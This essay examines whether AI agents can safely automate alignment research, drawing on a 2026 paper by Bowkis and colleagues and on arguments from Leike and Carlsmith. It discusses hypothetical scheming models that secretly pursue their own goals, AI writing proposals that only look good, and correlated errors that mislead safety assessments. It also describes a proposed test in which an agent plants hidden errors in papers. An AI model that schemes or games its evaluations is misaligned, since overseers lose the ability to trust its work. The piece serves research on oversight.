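The most ambitious use of AI checking is to have AI agents do most alignment research, as Leike proposed. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this could fail badly even if no agent tries to sabotage it. In the version they consider, each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is safe, and the danger is that a wrong assessment convinces everyone.

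Their argument starts from Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and experts can reasonably disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard because people's judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour after release may well be one of these hard tasks.

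Bowkis and colleagues expect errors on such tasks to be concentrated where reviewers are worst at spotting them, because training removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test file something like "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

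Even sound papers can together support a false conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each test whether a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. Each test gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model isn't scheming and 30% if it is. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and the results are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000.

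Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, each test gives a reassuring result 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming after ten reassuring results is then about 1 in 11, and more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistakes and still be far too confident that the model isn't scheming.

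In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that an ether carried light, and experiments eventually corrected them. But if people release a dangerous model because of a mistaken safety assessment, the correction may come too late. Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing forms of debate solve this. Debate can reduce a question to smaller ones, but some of those will still be fuzzy, and nobody has a good method for combining answers whose errors are related.

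Leike is more hopeful. He wants to start with research whose flaws people can confirm once someone points them out, even if they couldn't find them unaided. He also argues that good alignment ideas are easier to evaluate than to invent, because otherwise researchers could hardly convince one another of anything and would each have to come up with every idea separately. But he admits that AI would have an incentive to write proposals that only look good, and that it is hard to know which proposals people can judge reliably.

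In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. Researchers often have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, so they can rely less on checking the work itself. They may not have good reason to believe this of an AI. That weakens Leike's comparison, because researchers may convince one another partly through trust.

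Carlsmith nevertheless thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. Much of it resembles ordinary science, where experiments can prove an idea wrong and people have a fairly good record of judging the work. He would automate that part first and use the additional labour to test and improve methods such as scalable oversight. Those methods could then help with conceptual research, which people must judge mostly by thinking about the argument. Developers in other fields also need to evaluate AI's work, so they will face commercial pressure to solve part of the problem.

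Much of the disagreement is about how clear-cut the experimental part is. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for bad behaviour involves judgements about what to look for and how to interpret what a model did. For Carlsmith's plan to work, people only have to get enough of these judgements right at the start for the early research to improve the later evaluations.

The critic experiments support Leike's premise that people can confirm many flaws once someone points them out. But the people in these experiments were checking short summaries and programs, which contained most of what they needed to confirm a flaw. The debate experiments are closer to the hard case, because judges had arguments but no source that could settle the question. Accuracy stayed below 60% for individual judges in the main condition. Those judges were laypeople, though, and alignment researchers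 should do better in their own field.

The result for programs by Wen and colleagues supports the UK researchers' view that errors collect where reviewers are weakest. However, the corrected reading experiment shows that training can instead improve accuracy when the model and its reward have access to the evidence. On related errors, Carro and colleagues found that larger panels of AI judges weren't significantly more accurate. When all the judges were copies of one model, minorities that started out right abandoned the right answer more often than minorities that started out wrong adopted it. The pattern reversed with a mixture of models, which suggests that using different models might reduce the problem.

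Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. If the errors included both bugs in code and unjustified conclusions from sound experiments, comparing how often the second team caught each kind would show whether AI assistance still works on the fuzzy tasks where people need it most.
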